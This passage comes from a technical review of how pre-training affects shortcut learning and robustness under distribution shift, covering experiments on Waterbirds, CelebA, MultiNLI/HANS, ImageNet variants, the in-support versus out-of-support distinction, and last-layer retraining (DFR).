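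Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found a way to give counterexamples more influence without knowing what the shortcut is. They trained a simple model that ignores word order and noted which examples it never learned, or learned and later got wrong. MultiNLI had 63,390 of these "forgettable" examples, which included a higher share of counterexamples than the dataset as a whole. After ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers trained BERT-base for three more passes on these examples alone. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9 to 70.5 per cent, while training on the same number of random examples raised it only to 63.6. On PAWS, the method raised BERT-base's score from 34.5 to 48.8. Accuracy on the ordinary tests fell by one or two points.

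### Vision transformers on Waterbirds

In a 2022 preprint, Ghosal and colleagues asked the same questions about images. They pre-trained image networks on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images, and then fully fine-tuned them on Waterbirds. The vision transformer ViT-B reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3 per cent after ImageNet-21k, while DeiT-B, which has the same architecture, reached 44.6 per cent after ImageNet-1k. BiT R50x3, a large convolutional network, reached 80.5 per cent after ImageNet-21k and 60.3 per cent after ImageNet-1k.

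The gap between the two transformers overstates the effect of the data, because DeiT's pre-training also used different image augmentation. The later journal version by Ghosal and colleagues makes a fairer comparison by testing each family of networks after both datasets. These are the worst-group accuracies for the largest model in each family:

| Model | After ImageNet-1k | After ImageNet-21k |
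|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-Base (transformer) | 69.6 | 82.5 |
| Swin-Base (transformer) | 61.7 | 87.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| BiT R50x3 (convolutional) | 60.3 | 80.5 |

Pre-training on the larger dataset raised scores in every model family, by 11 to 26 points. But DeiT-III-Base, a later version of DeiT-B with a new training recipe, scored 25 points more than DeiT-B after pre-training on the same dataset, ImageNet-1k, so the recipe can evidently matter as much as the data. This result also contradicts the preprint's conclusion that transformers are less robust than convolutional networks when the pre-training dataset is small. Fine-tuning settings matter too. When Ghosal and colleagues added CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, the smallest BiT model's score fell from 75.1 to 40.8 per cent.

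The effect of model size depended on the pre-training data. The largest model in each of the four families had the highest worst-group accuracy after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, but never after pre-training on ImageNet-1k. With ImageNet-21k, for example, Swin's worst-group accuracy rose from 78.5 per cent in its smallest version to 87.5 per cent in its largest. With ImageNet-1k, its middle version was slightly more accurate than the others, at 62.5 per cent. Earlier theory predicted that a network with more weights than it needs can do worse on rare groups, and a larger pre-training set seems to remove much of that risk.

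Some of the gain on Waterbirds may come from pre-training on more kinds of bird, since ImageNet-21k has about 20 times as many categories as ImageNet-1k. The larger dataset helped less on CelebA, where the task was to recognise grey hair and 80 per cent of the grey-haired people were men. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 87.2 to 93.7 per cent for DeiT-III-Base and from 88.3 to 89.8 per cent for BiT R50x3.

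As in the language experiments, the advantage depends on having some counterexamples. When Ghosal and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the waterbirds on land, leaving about five, a small BiT model fell to near chance on its worst group, while a small ViT declined more gradually. They also shrank the whole dataset to a tenth of its size, which kept the share of counterexamples at about 5 per cent. DeiT-III-Base dropped from 82.5 to 60.6 per cent, and BiT R50x3 from 80.5 to 52.2. The number of counterexamples therefore probably matters as well as their share, although these models also had fewer birds of every kind. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 46.4 per cent for standard training with no counterexamples, compared with 64.9 on the usual version of the dataset.

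### Learning the rule or memorising the exceptions

Ghosal and colleagues trained ViT and BiT models on Waterbirds without pre-training. All of them classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but their worst-group accuracy on new images was close to zero. The models had apparently relied on the background and memorised the exceptions. A pre-trained ViT-B also fits every training image, but what it learns from the exceptions carries over to new birds.

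Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse when a linear classifier takes each route. With little or no penalty on large weights, training leads towards the classifier that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. If v_k is how far the classifier relies on direction k of the features, and λ_k is how much the data vary in that direction, this sum equals

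Σ v_k² / λ_k

Relying on a feature that varies strongly is therefore cheap. Backgrounds often produce such features, because they fill most of the picture.

A simplified calculation, with numbers taken from their simulations, shows how this affects counterexamples. Suppose the background feature is +5 for water and −5 for land. A weight of 0.2 gives every ordinary example a score of 1 and adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the sum of squared weights. A counterexample gets −1 and has to gain 2. Each image also has many random details that no other image shares. If these have a combined length of 20, a weight of 0.1 along them provides the missing 2 and adds 0.01 to the sum. Memorising m counterexamples on top of the background rule therefore brings the sum to 0.04 + 0.01m.

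The alternative is to use the bird. If the bird feature is +s for waterbirds and −s for landbirds, a weight of 1/s gets everything right at a cost of 1/s²:

| Strength of the bird feature (s) | Cost of using the bird | Counterexamples needed before the bird is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 97 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 22 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 3 |

If pre-training makes the bird feature four times as strong, three counterexamples have the same effect as 97 would without it. Pre-training may strengthen background features too, but even if using the background required no weight, the last column would only rise to 101, 26 and 7. A real classifier mixes the two strategies, so the change is gradual, and the random details of real images overlap. Still, in simulations with 1,000 examples, about a tenth of them counterexamples, Holstege and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression relied on the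 spurious feature and used noise to fit the counterexamples. When they rescaled the features so that all directions varied equally, accuracy on the worst group improved greatly.

The calculation treats the features as fixed, and the journal version of Ghosal and colleagues' paper suggests that fixed features are not enough. On the worst group of Waterbirds, ViT-B scored 68.3 per cent with linear probing and 89.3 per cent after full fine-tuning. The smaller ViT-S scored 35.9 and 85.5 per cent. However, the ViT-S probe classified only 39.3 per cent of the worst group correctly even in the training data. It had neither memorised the exceptions nor learned a rule from them, so its low test score is weak evidence of what the frozen features could support.

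### Newer encoders and language models

Frozen features from newer encoders do much better. In *A²*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) trained linear probes on four sizes of the self-supervised encoder DINOv2, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose with model size, from 72.7 per cent to 84.0, 89.3 and 92.8. The two largest match or beat the fully fine-tuned ViT-B from 2022.

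Part of this success is easier to achieve than it looks, because the birds in this dataset tend to be in the middle of the picture. Cropping each image to its centre, which requires no knowledge of birds, raised the smallest model's accuracy from 72.7 to 78.7 per cent.

Size alone does not explain the scores either. A linear probe on the ViT-L version of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of OpenAI's CLIP, got 69.2 per cent, 20 points below DINOv2's ViT-L. The same OpenCLIP model got 46.9 per cent when used zero-shot, with no target data and so no counterexamples to learn from. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a similar 47.2 per cent for a convolutional CLIP model. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (November 2026) tested a ResNet-50, CLIP, DINOv2 and an ImageNet transformer on Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that worst-group accuracy with standard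 training still ranged from 20 to 84 per cent.

A result from Rammohan and colleagues complicates the claim that pre-trained models need counterexamples. In their version of a cats-and-dogs dataset, every training cat is indoors and every training dog outdoors, and the test set reverses this. Linear probes on DINOv2, trained without counterexamples, still scored 56.0 per cent on the worst group with the smallest encoder, 79.2 with the second largest and 76.8 with the largest. A strong enough core feature can apparently compete with the background even when nothing in the training data favours it. This fits the weight calculation, in which a classifier with no exceptions to memorise spreads its weight over both features according to their strength. Tu and colleagues' conclusion that pre-training does not help with unseen patterns may hold for BERT and word order but not for encoders that already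 separate cats from dogs.

In language tasks, a larger model still depended on counterexamples. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with about 20 times as many parameters as BERT-large. They counted only 241 counterexamples to the word-overlap rule in MultiNLI, fewer than Tu and colleagues had, and 2,139 pairs that follow it. They then trained the model further on up to 73,080 machine-written pairs, chosen so that the hypothesis used only words from the premise whenever the premise entailed it, and never otherwise. The model's accuracy on the HANS pairs that break the rule dropped towards zero. This test is harsher than removing counterexamples from MultiNLI, because it also makes the shortcut hold for every entailment. But in most of these runs the model had already trained on MultiNLI's counterexamples,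 and that did not prevent the drop.

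## Which failures can pre-training fix?

The gains on HANS and Waterbirds suggest that pre-training helps models resist shortcuts in the target data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), however, argue that as a rule of thumb, pre-training helps a model handle kinds of input missing from the target data but does not correct for biases in that data. Much of the disagreement comes from the metric, since they measure effective robustness instead of raw accuracy on the hard examples.

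### In-support and out-of-support shifts

An in-support shift changes how often each kind of input occurs but adds no new kinds. Suppose a model learns to tell cats from dogs using images in which 90 per cent of the cats are indoors and 90 per cent of the dogs are outdoors. When the model is used, these proportions are reversed. A model that relies on the setting will now mostly be wrong, although its training data included cats and dogs in both settings.

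An out-of-support shift brings inputs that could not reasonably have been drawn from the training distribution. If all the training photographs were taken in daytime and the model must work at night, it has no examples of how darkness changes a cat's appearance. A source model could supply what is missing, such as features that respond little to lighting. In the first case, the training data already contain what the model needs but favor the wrong rule.

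A failure caused by a shortcut can belong to either type. If every cat in the training data is indoors and every dog is outdoors, a test set of outdoor cats and indoor dogs is an out-of-support shift, because neither combination appeared in training. Rammohan and colleagues reported that DINOv2 succeeded on such a dataset, which is consistent with the rule of thumb.

### A theorem about initial weights

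The rule comes from a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss. Let W be the span of the target inputs, meaning everything that one can build by adding and subtracting multiples of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, with a suitable step size, ends at the weights

ŵ = w* + P⊥w₀

Here w₀ stands for the initial weights, and P⊥ keeps only the part perpendicular to every target input. The term w* lies in W and depends only on the target data.

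The term P⊥w₀ is the part of the initial weights that training never changes, like the weight on the yellow square in the linear argument about bias transfer. The theorem adds that w* doesn't depend on the starting point. The proof has two steps. First, adding a component perpendicular to W to the weights doesn't change any score on the target data, so the gradients stay the same, and two runs that differ only in that component take identical steps. Second, the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped) within W, so it has a single lowest point, which every run reaches. Initialisation therefore cannot affect the classifier's behaviour on inputs in W, but it can affect its behaviour on any input outside W.

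A small calculation shows how strong this is. Suppose one input records whether the animal looks like a cat (+1) or a dog (−1), and another whether the setting is indoors (+1) or outdoors (−1). The first matches the true label 80 per cent of the time, the second 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. With a large dataset, training ends with a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 on the animal and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 on the setting, so the model follows the setting whenever the two disagree. If the settings are reversed, accuracy falls from 90 to 10 per cent. A source model that started with weights of 5 and 0, ignoring the setting, would end up with the same weights.

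If the classifier has a third input that is 0 by day and 1 at night, daytime training never changes that input's weight. If pre-training has set the weight to 0, the classifier treats night photographs like any others. If a random start has set it to 4, the classifier labels every animal at night a cat, because the other two inputs can subtract at most 3.59.

### Where deep networks depart from the theorem

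The theorem assumes that the target inputs don't span the whole input space and that the loss has a minimum. The second assumption fails when a classifier can get every training example right, because scaling up its weights then always lowers the loss. Many of the networks fine-tuned on Waterbirds fit every training image. The final weights of such a network depend on when training stops, and may depend on its starting weights.

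The first assumption is also awkward, because ImageNet has far more training images than a standard input image has pixel values, so the images almost certainly span the entire pixel space. Taken literally, the theorem would then imply that pre-training never matters for a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's raw pixels, even for photographs turned upside down. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the theorem for intuition, and "could reasonably have been drawn from the training data" is a much narrower condition than "lies in the span".

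The most important difference from the theorem is that pre-training changes the features that the final layer receives, which the theorem holds fixed. Suppose better features raise the reliability of the animal signal from 80 to 95 per cent. Its weight becomes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, which is more than the setting's 2.20, so the model now follows the animal whenever the two signals disagree. Accuracy with reversed settings rises from 10 to 95 per cent. This is consistent with the theorem and plausibly explains why strong encoders do so well on Waterbirds.

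### Four artificial shifts

Whether the intuition carries over to deep networks is therefore a matter for experiment. Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways:

| Shift | Training images | Test images under the shift | Type | Effective robustness from pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half tinted in a colour tied to the category, half in a random colour | All tinted in a random colour | In-support | Close to zero |
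| Label shift | 500 categories four times as common as the other 500 | Common and rare categories swapped | In-support | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No tint | All tinted in a random colour | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

The two tint experiments make the best comparison because they tint the shifted test images the same way and differ only in their training images. Pre-training helped when tints were new to the model, but gave no extra help when the model had learned to use them from the training data.

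The pre-trained models were CLIP and AugReg, both ViT-B/32 vision transformers. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights. In some runs, they first trained the final layer alone or, for CLIP, set it from the category names. None of these variants gave effective robustness on the in-support shifts. The baseline is fairly limited because it comes from one architecture, trained from scratch and tested at different stages of training, though its points did fall close to a line.

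The result also depends on fine-tuning the model properly. With a low learning rate or only a few passes over the data, CLIP kept substantial effective robustness even under the spurious tint. These settings barely changed a model that had never been exposed to the tints. They also generally gave lower accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted test, so a developer choosing settings by accuracy on the ordinary test would reject them.

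### Natural shifts, divided in two

The same contrast had appeared in ready-made models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted a line to the accuracies of 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, then compared 55 pre-trained networks with it. Some pre-trained networks were far above the line on the drawings of ImageNet Sketch, but on ImageNetV2, the newly collected test set, the best was only 1.80 percentage points above it. The 55 included a model with a billion parameters, pre-trained on two billion captioned images, so insufficient size alone evidently does not explain the small gain.

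A natural shift usually mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs. To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned a large CLIP model to guess whether an image came from ImageNet or from the shifted dataset. From its calibrated guesses they estimated the ratio p_ref(x)/p_shift(x), which compares how likely an image x is under each distribution. Images with a ratio of at least 0.2 went into the in-support part and the rest into the out-of-support part:

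| Dataset | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Very little on either part |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Much higher on the out-of-support part |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures, cartoons) | 588 | 29,412 | Much higher on the out-of-support part |

The in-support samples are small. With 162 images, the margin of error on one model's accuracy can be nearly eight percentage points. Some of this noise cancels out because all the models are tested on the same images, but averaging over 55 models doesn't remove the rest.

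Pre-training might also help more on the out-of-support images because they are harder and leave more room for improvement. To test this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave extra weight to the easier out-of-support images until both parts had the same spread of difficulty, measured by how many models trained from scratch got each image wrong. Pre-training's advantage on the out-of-support part shrank but remained large.

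ImageNetV2 fits the rule less well. Four-fifths of it counts as out-of-support, yet pre-training added almost nothing there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that the two parts look alike, and suggest that ImageNetV2 is difficult because it has more hard examples, not new kinds of them. The sorting method may also be flawed. CLIP encoders pick up traces of file processing, so the model that sorted the images could have told the datasets apart by those traces rather than by what the pictures show.

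### How large gains can mean no effective robustness

Ghosal and colleagues found that the largest BiT network they tested was 20 points more accurate on the worst group of Waterbirds when it was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k. Its average accuracy also rose, from 87.0 to 94.9 per cent. If a network trained from scratch had the same average accuracy and did equally well on the worst group, the pre-trained network would have no effective robustness.

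The cat and dog calculation works this way. Better features raised accuracy under the reversed settings from 10 to 95 per cent, but any model with an equally reliable animal signal would do the same, whether or not the signal came from pre-training. Pre-training would then be an easier way to get a better model, and that model would be as robust as other models of the same quality. That is still a good reason to use pre-training for a developer who has a few thousand images and could never train such a model from scratch.

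Results on CelebA directly support this reading. CLIP, fine-tuned on the full dataset to recognise blond hair, had very little effective robustness compared with networks trained from scratch. The question is still open for Waterbirds. Ghosal and colleagues seem to report plain averages over the evenly split test set, which already include much of what worst-group accuracy measures. A proper test would plot worst-group accuracy against accuracy on data with the same skewed mix as the training set, for many networks trained from scratch.

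A plot of worst-group accuracy against average accuracy might not give a straight line. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the two for 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. Models with better averages generally did better on the worst group, but many Waterbirds models scored around 20 per cent on that group whatever their average. On CelebA, the best worst-group score, 51 per cent, came from a ResNet-101 with an average of 95.45 per cent, while a much larger network with an average of 96.2 per cent did worse on the worst group.

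Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, plotted accuracy on common examples against accuracy on rare ones for 500 models per dataset. The points formed a crescent instead of a line, and the crescent bent more when the spurious correlation in the training data was stronger. The crescent appeared both in models pre-trained on ImageNet and in models trained from scratch. Along parts of the curve, models that did better on the common examples did consistently worse on the rare ones.

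The cat and dog classifier has an extreme version of such a curve. As the animal signal's reliability rises from 50 to 89 per cent, accuracy stays at 90 per cent on the ordinary test and 10 per cent under the reversed settings. Just past 90 per cent, the animal signal becomes more reliable than the setting, and accuracy under the shift jumps. A straight line fitted to weak models would badly underestimate the accuracy stronger ones should reach under the shift, so a strong pre-trained model would seem to have effective robustness when it was only further along the same curve.

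Wrong labels can reverse the relationship. On handwritten digits with a colour that partly predicts the label, Sanyal and colleagues found no reversal if training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels. The sign of the slope can therefore depend on how long the baseline models train.

### The exception at 90 per cent

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the spurious tint. Effective robustness stayed close to zero at every strength except the highest reported, where 90 per cent of the training images had their category's colour and the pre-trained models did better than predicted from the line. They suggest that this shift is close to an out-of-support one, because random tints are rare in the training data, and that a pre-trained model may extrapolate better from the few there are.

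They explain the language results of Tu and colleagues in the same way. Counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut are so rare in MultiNLI that the HANS pairs that break it are nearly a new kind of input. Pre-training can then help the model extrapolate from those few counterexamples to a limited extent, but they think it does not remove the underlying bias. Curvature might also explain part of the 90 per cent exception, since Liang and colleagues found that the relationship curves more when correlations are stronger.

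This explanation makes the boundary between the two types of shift a matter of degree, so how a shift is classified depends on the cut-off. When 90 per cent of the training images have their category's colour, only about a tenth have a random colour, compared with all of the test images. That ratio of 0.1 is below the researchers' cut-off of 0.2, so the exception would count as out-of-support. The cats and dogs would too, although they were the textbook case of an in-support shift, because outdoor cats make up 5 per cent of the training images and 45 per cent of the images after the reversal, a ratio of 0.11.

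By this standard, the rule of thumb also leaves room for pre-training to help on Waterbirds, where waterbirds on land make up 1.2 per cent of the training images and about 11 per cent of the evenly split test set, again a ratio of about 0.1. The rule of thumb firmly predicts no special advantage from pre-training only when correlations are milder and the training data contain enough counterexamples for a model to learn the right rule. The field's most popular benchmarks have stronger correlations than that.

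### Which new kinds of input does pre-training help with?

Pre-training can help when a shift brings new kinds of input, but it doesn't always. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied what the source model needs for it to help in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. Their target task was iWildCam, in which a network identifies 182 species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The shifted test set comes from cameras not in the training data. Since a fixed camera always films the same scene, a network can learn to associate a background with the animals that pass it, but every background in the shifted test set is new.

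Earlier work by Miller and colleagues had found an unusually large benefit from ImageNet pre-training on this dataset. Ramanujan and colleagues changed the pre-training data in one respect at a time, fine-tuned several kinds of network on about 130,000 wildlife photographs, and compared the resulting lines:

| Pre-training data | Effective robustness on iWildCam |
|---|---|
| 25,000 images from ImageNet | Lower than with all of ImageNet, but well above training from scratch |
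| 5,000 images | About the same as training from scratch |
| ImageNet with 232 broad labels instead of 1,000 | Slightly lower |
| ImageNet with 5 very broad labels | Lower, but still well above training from scratch |
| Only ImageNet's objects, compared with only its animals | About the same |
| Fewer subtypes within each category, same number of images | No change |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) instead of ImageNet | About the same |
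| Artificial fractal patterns | Much lower, but above training from scratch |

The quantity of pre-training data mattered most, and even 25,000 images, about a fifth as many as in the target dataset, made a clear difference. Most surprisingly, networks pre-trained on furniture and vehicles were about as robust on wildlife as networks pre-trained on animals, though slightly less accurate. The benefit of pre-training here apparently did not come from knowledge of animals. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that training on many varied classes teaches a network to ignore irrelevant changes in general.

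Images from Stable Diffusion worked as well as photographs at 150,000 images, but slightly worse at 1.2 million. CLIP models had far more pre-training data than ImageNet models and scored higher on both tests, but they were on the same line and so had no additional effective robustness.

These findings may not apply to other shifts. The researchers also tried DomainNet, which has pictures of the same things in several styles. ImageNet pre-training gave no clear effective robustness for most pairs of training and test styles. The main exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches, where the details of pre-training mattered more. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 232 removed the whole benefit for this pair, although it had done little harm on iWildCam. Nobody has yet identified what iWildCam and this pair have in common that the other pairs lack.

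*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) narrows the conditions further. It tests methods for fine-tuning CLIP on several styles of image so that it works on a style it has not trained on. Before fine-tuning, the researchers computed an alignment score for each test image, defined as the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for the image and its features for a phrase containing the correct label, such as "a photo of a bird".

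The score strongly predicted success after fine-tuning. Accuracy was close to zero for images with low alignment and close to perfect for those with high alignment. Whether the pre-training data contained a similar-looking image was a much weaker predictor. When Teterwak and colleagues split five standard datasets by alignment, every method they tested did poorly on the low-alignment part, and recent methods did no better than older ones. On the high-alignment part, some methods outperformed a model trained on the test style itself.

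The correlation doesn't prove that pre-training causes the whole difference, because an image that CLIP cannot match to its label may be hard for any model. But it does suggest that fine-tuning mostly preserves what the source model could already do with unfamiliar styles and adds little. What a model inherits from pre-training can also make it less robust. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that if tennis balls began to appear in CIFAR-10's test images, a model trained from scratch would be more robust than the ImageNet models that Salman and colleagues studied.

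### Sixty-four edited portraits

If pre-training handles unfamiliar inputs, the target data only have to be free of bias, not large or varied, and a small dataset is much easier to clean than a large one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where 24 per cent of the women but only 2 per cent of the men are blond.

They took portraits of women and used an image editor to switch the hair in each one between blond and not blond. The editor sometimes changed skin or eye colour as well, so they kept only its changes within the hair. Each dataset contained both versions of every portrait, so age, hairstyle and everything else were equally common in the two classes. The smallest datasets had 64 images, from 32 women.

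CLIP fine-tuned on 64 of these images had high accuracy and high effective robustness. Its worst-group accuracy was clearly higher than that of the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Networks trained from scratch on the edited portraits also became more robust, but were much less accurate, even with many more examples. As the rule of thumb predicts, the pre-trained model was better at transferring what it had learned from women to men, who were a new kind of input here.

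The figure of 64 somewhat understates the effort, because the researchers chose the learning rate by averaging results over 32 such datasets, which a developer with only 64 images could not do. CLIP also began as a working classifier, since the researchers set its final layer from the words "blond" and "non-blond". Some of its robustness may simply have survived because training on so few images changed it little, as with the gentle fine-tuning in the tint experiment. Still, the comparison with the full dataset is striking. A set of 64 unedited portraits of women, half of them blond, also gave an accurate and robust model, though the edited portraits worked better.

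### Satellite images from later years

A developer who can't get a clean dataset can combine pre-training with a method designed to counter bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on FMoW, a dataset of satellite images that models must classify by building type or land use. FMoW poses two problems at once. The test images, from 2016 and 2017, are newer than the training images, from 2002 to 2012. Models also tend to do worse on regions with fewer training images, so the score is the accuracy on the region where the model does worst.

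The researchers started from a CLIP ResNet-50 to address the newer images. They retrained only the final layer, on data with equal weight for every region, to address the uneven representation of regions. Each measure alone gave some effective robustness over a baseline of 100 networks trained from scratch, and combining them gave more.

They then identified the test images that each method corrected, meaning images the baseline usually got wrong and the improved model usually got right. The images corrected by pre-training and by retraining the final layer overlapped little, and the combined model corrected most of both sets. This is better evidence for two separate failures than the overall scores, which could also have risen if each method had fixed part of the same problem.

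The separation is not entirely clean, because the data for the final layer came from a later period than the training images. Retraining on that data can adapt the model to newer images as well as balance the regions. Izmailov and colleagues say this is why retraining improved even models already trained with Group DRO on this dataset, but not on others. Ramanujan and colleagues list FMoW among the datasets where pre-training does not shift the line. Their result may differ from that of Cohen-Wang and colleagues because the latter scored the worst region instead of all regions together.

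In a more controlled version, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave 80 per cent of CIFAR-10's training images a tint tied to their class, then tested on images with random tints and a black border. They used pre-training to help with the border and training on random tints to remove the tint shortcut. Combining the two interventions gave the highest accuracy under the shift but not the highest effective robustness. The images that each intervention corrected overlapped more than on FMoW. Every test image had both problems, so a model that could handle only one might still get the image wrong.

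## Does the fault lie in the features or in the final layer?

In the satellite-image experiment, retraining only the final layer reduced a regional bias. This can only work if the features already contain what the task needs and the final layer weights them badly. If the features mix the bird with its background, no final-layer weights can fully separate the two, and the developer has to change the rest of the network or start from a different source model.

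### Deep Feature Reweighting

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko and colleagues tested where the fault lies with a method called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

1. Fine-tune a source model on the whole training set in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Freeze the features and throw away the final layer.
3. Train a new final layer by logistic regression on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size.

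The balanced data come from the validation set. In Waterbirds, that set has 133 waterbirds on each background, so a sample balanced across the four groups of bird type and background has 532 images, far fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. To limit overfitting, the researchers added a penalty that sets the weights of irrelevant features to zero, and averaged the weights from ten balanced samples.

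These are the worst-group accuracies, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 on the image datasets and BERT on the text datasets:

| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

DFR roughly matches Group DRO while using fewer group labels. The comparison slightly favours DFR, because it trains on validation data that Group DRO uses only to choose settings. DFR lowers average accuracy, however, from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent on Waterbirds and from 95.3 to 91.3 per cent on CelebA. Some loss is expected, since these averages weight each group by its share of the skewed training set, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer.

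Because DFR leaves the features alone, the fine-tuned networks must already have had features for the birds and the hair. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds by training networks on several versions of the dataset and testing them on birds against a plain grey background:

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent on the matching background | 91.9 | 94.7 |
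| 95 per cent on the matching background | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| All on the matching background | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained without any counterexamples, yet it recognised birds about as well as the others when the background was removed. The network in the last row was trained on the birds without backgrounds, but still scored only 75.2 per cent on its worst group when backgrounds were present. Backgrounds can evidently mislead a network even if nothing in the target data links them to a label.

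### How far pre-training decides the quality of the features

All the networks in the grey-background test were pre-trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so pre-training may partly explain the result. Izmailov and colleagues studied this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, using DFR to compare the features of different models. If every model gets a new final layer trained on balanced data, the remaining differences in worst-group accuracy reflect the features.

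By this measure, methods designed for robustness barely improved the features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6 per cent with Group DRO and 68.8 per cent with standard training. With new final layers, Group DRO reached 90.0 per cent and standard training 91.1. Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method beat standard training by more than one or two points once the final layer was replaced. Group DRO apparently works mostly by finding better weights for the final layer.

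The choice of source model mattered much more. A ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet features and only its final layer trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2 per cent. Fine-tuning the features on Waterbirds raised this to 92.9. ConvNeXt Large, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, reached 94.0 without fine-tuning and 94.3 with it. On CelebA, the best network without features fine-tuned on portraits reached 88.3 per cent, and the best fine-tuned network reached 92.2.

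Networks with random starting weights did poorly on Waterbirds and satellite images, even with a balanced final layer. On CelebA they did only slightly worse than pre-trained networks, perhaps because its training set is large enough to learn good features from scratch.

After the final layers were retrained on balanced data, the worst-group accuracy of different networks also rose almost linearly with their average accuracy on every image dataset except chest X-rays, including Waterbirds and CelebA, where the relationship had been irregular before retraining. Better pre-training therefore seems to improve the core features along with everything else the network learns. This fits the finding that pre-training can raise worst-group accuracy a lot without adding effective robustness.

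Studies agree less about which kind of pre-training works best. Izmailov and colleagues compared ResNet-50s pre-trained on ImageNet-1k and found that pre-training with labels gave the best features, with self-supervised methods close behind. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) found that self-supervised models did clearly better on Waterbirds and satellite images with the same pre-training dataset. That study averaged over several training methods and included transformers, so the final layers or the architectures may explain the disagreement. It still recommends pre-training with labels for recognising objects if enough data are available.

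Training settings can also improve the final layer without improving the features. On CelebA, a model trained with no penalty on large weights had a worst-group accuracy about five points below that of the best setting, but after DFR it was the best of all. Some kinds of augmentation make the features worse. Random erasing, which blanks out a block of each training image, reduced worst-group accuracy after DFR on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the block can cover a whole bird but rarely a whole background, which makes the network more likely to rely on the background.

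### When the features are at fault

Kirichenko and colleagues also looked for cases where balanced retraining fails. They put a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second picture that determined the label, and trained small networks from scratch. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and had zero per cent accuracy on their worst group. Retraining the final layer still gave high accuracy when the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in only 99 per cent of images, retraining recovered nearly all of the achievable accuracy in every version, including the photographs. A few counterexamples were apparently enough for the network to learn the harder feature, even though the final layer underused that feature before retraining.

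Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, used a similar test to separate the two faults. They trained features on images in which digits and photographs matched perfectly, then fitted one final layer to those images and another to images in which digits and photographs were paired at random. They define the linear head bias as

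b = acc(f, c_o) − acc(f, c_i)

where f stands for the frozen features, c_o for the final layer trained on the random pairs, and c_i for the one trained on the matching pairs. Both accuracies come from randomly paired test images. A large b means that the features contained the answer and the original final layer failed to use it. For recognising the photograph, the averages in per cent were:

| How the features were trained | Final layer from matching pairs | Final layer from random pairs | b |
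|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 50.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Self-supervised | 51.3 | 86.1 | 34.8 |
| Autoencoders | 50.6 | 79.9 | 29.3 |

Autoencoders learn to compress and reconstruct images. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, so all three approaches look equally bad with the original final layer. Results with the new final layer show that the label-trained features contained almost no usable information about the photograph, while the others contained plenty. This makes sense because a network trained with labels can predict them from the digit alone, whereas the other methods train it to represent more of the image.

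The contrast was much weaker on real data. On tissue slides from different hospitals, b averaged 7.4 points for label-trained features and 8.8 for self-supervised ones, and accuracy with the new final layer was 86.8 and 89.8 per cent respectively. On satellite images, label-trained features did best, with 35.6 per cent accuracy on the worst region compared with 29.6. Self-supervision's advantage in the digit test therefore probably depends on the perfect correlation in that test.

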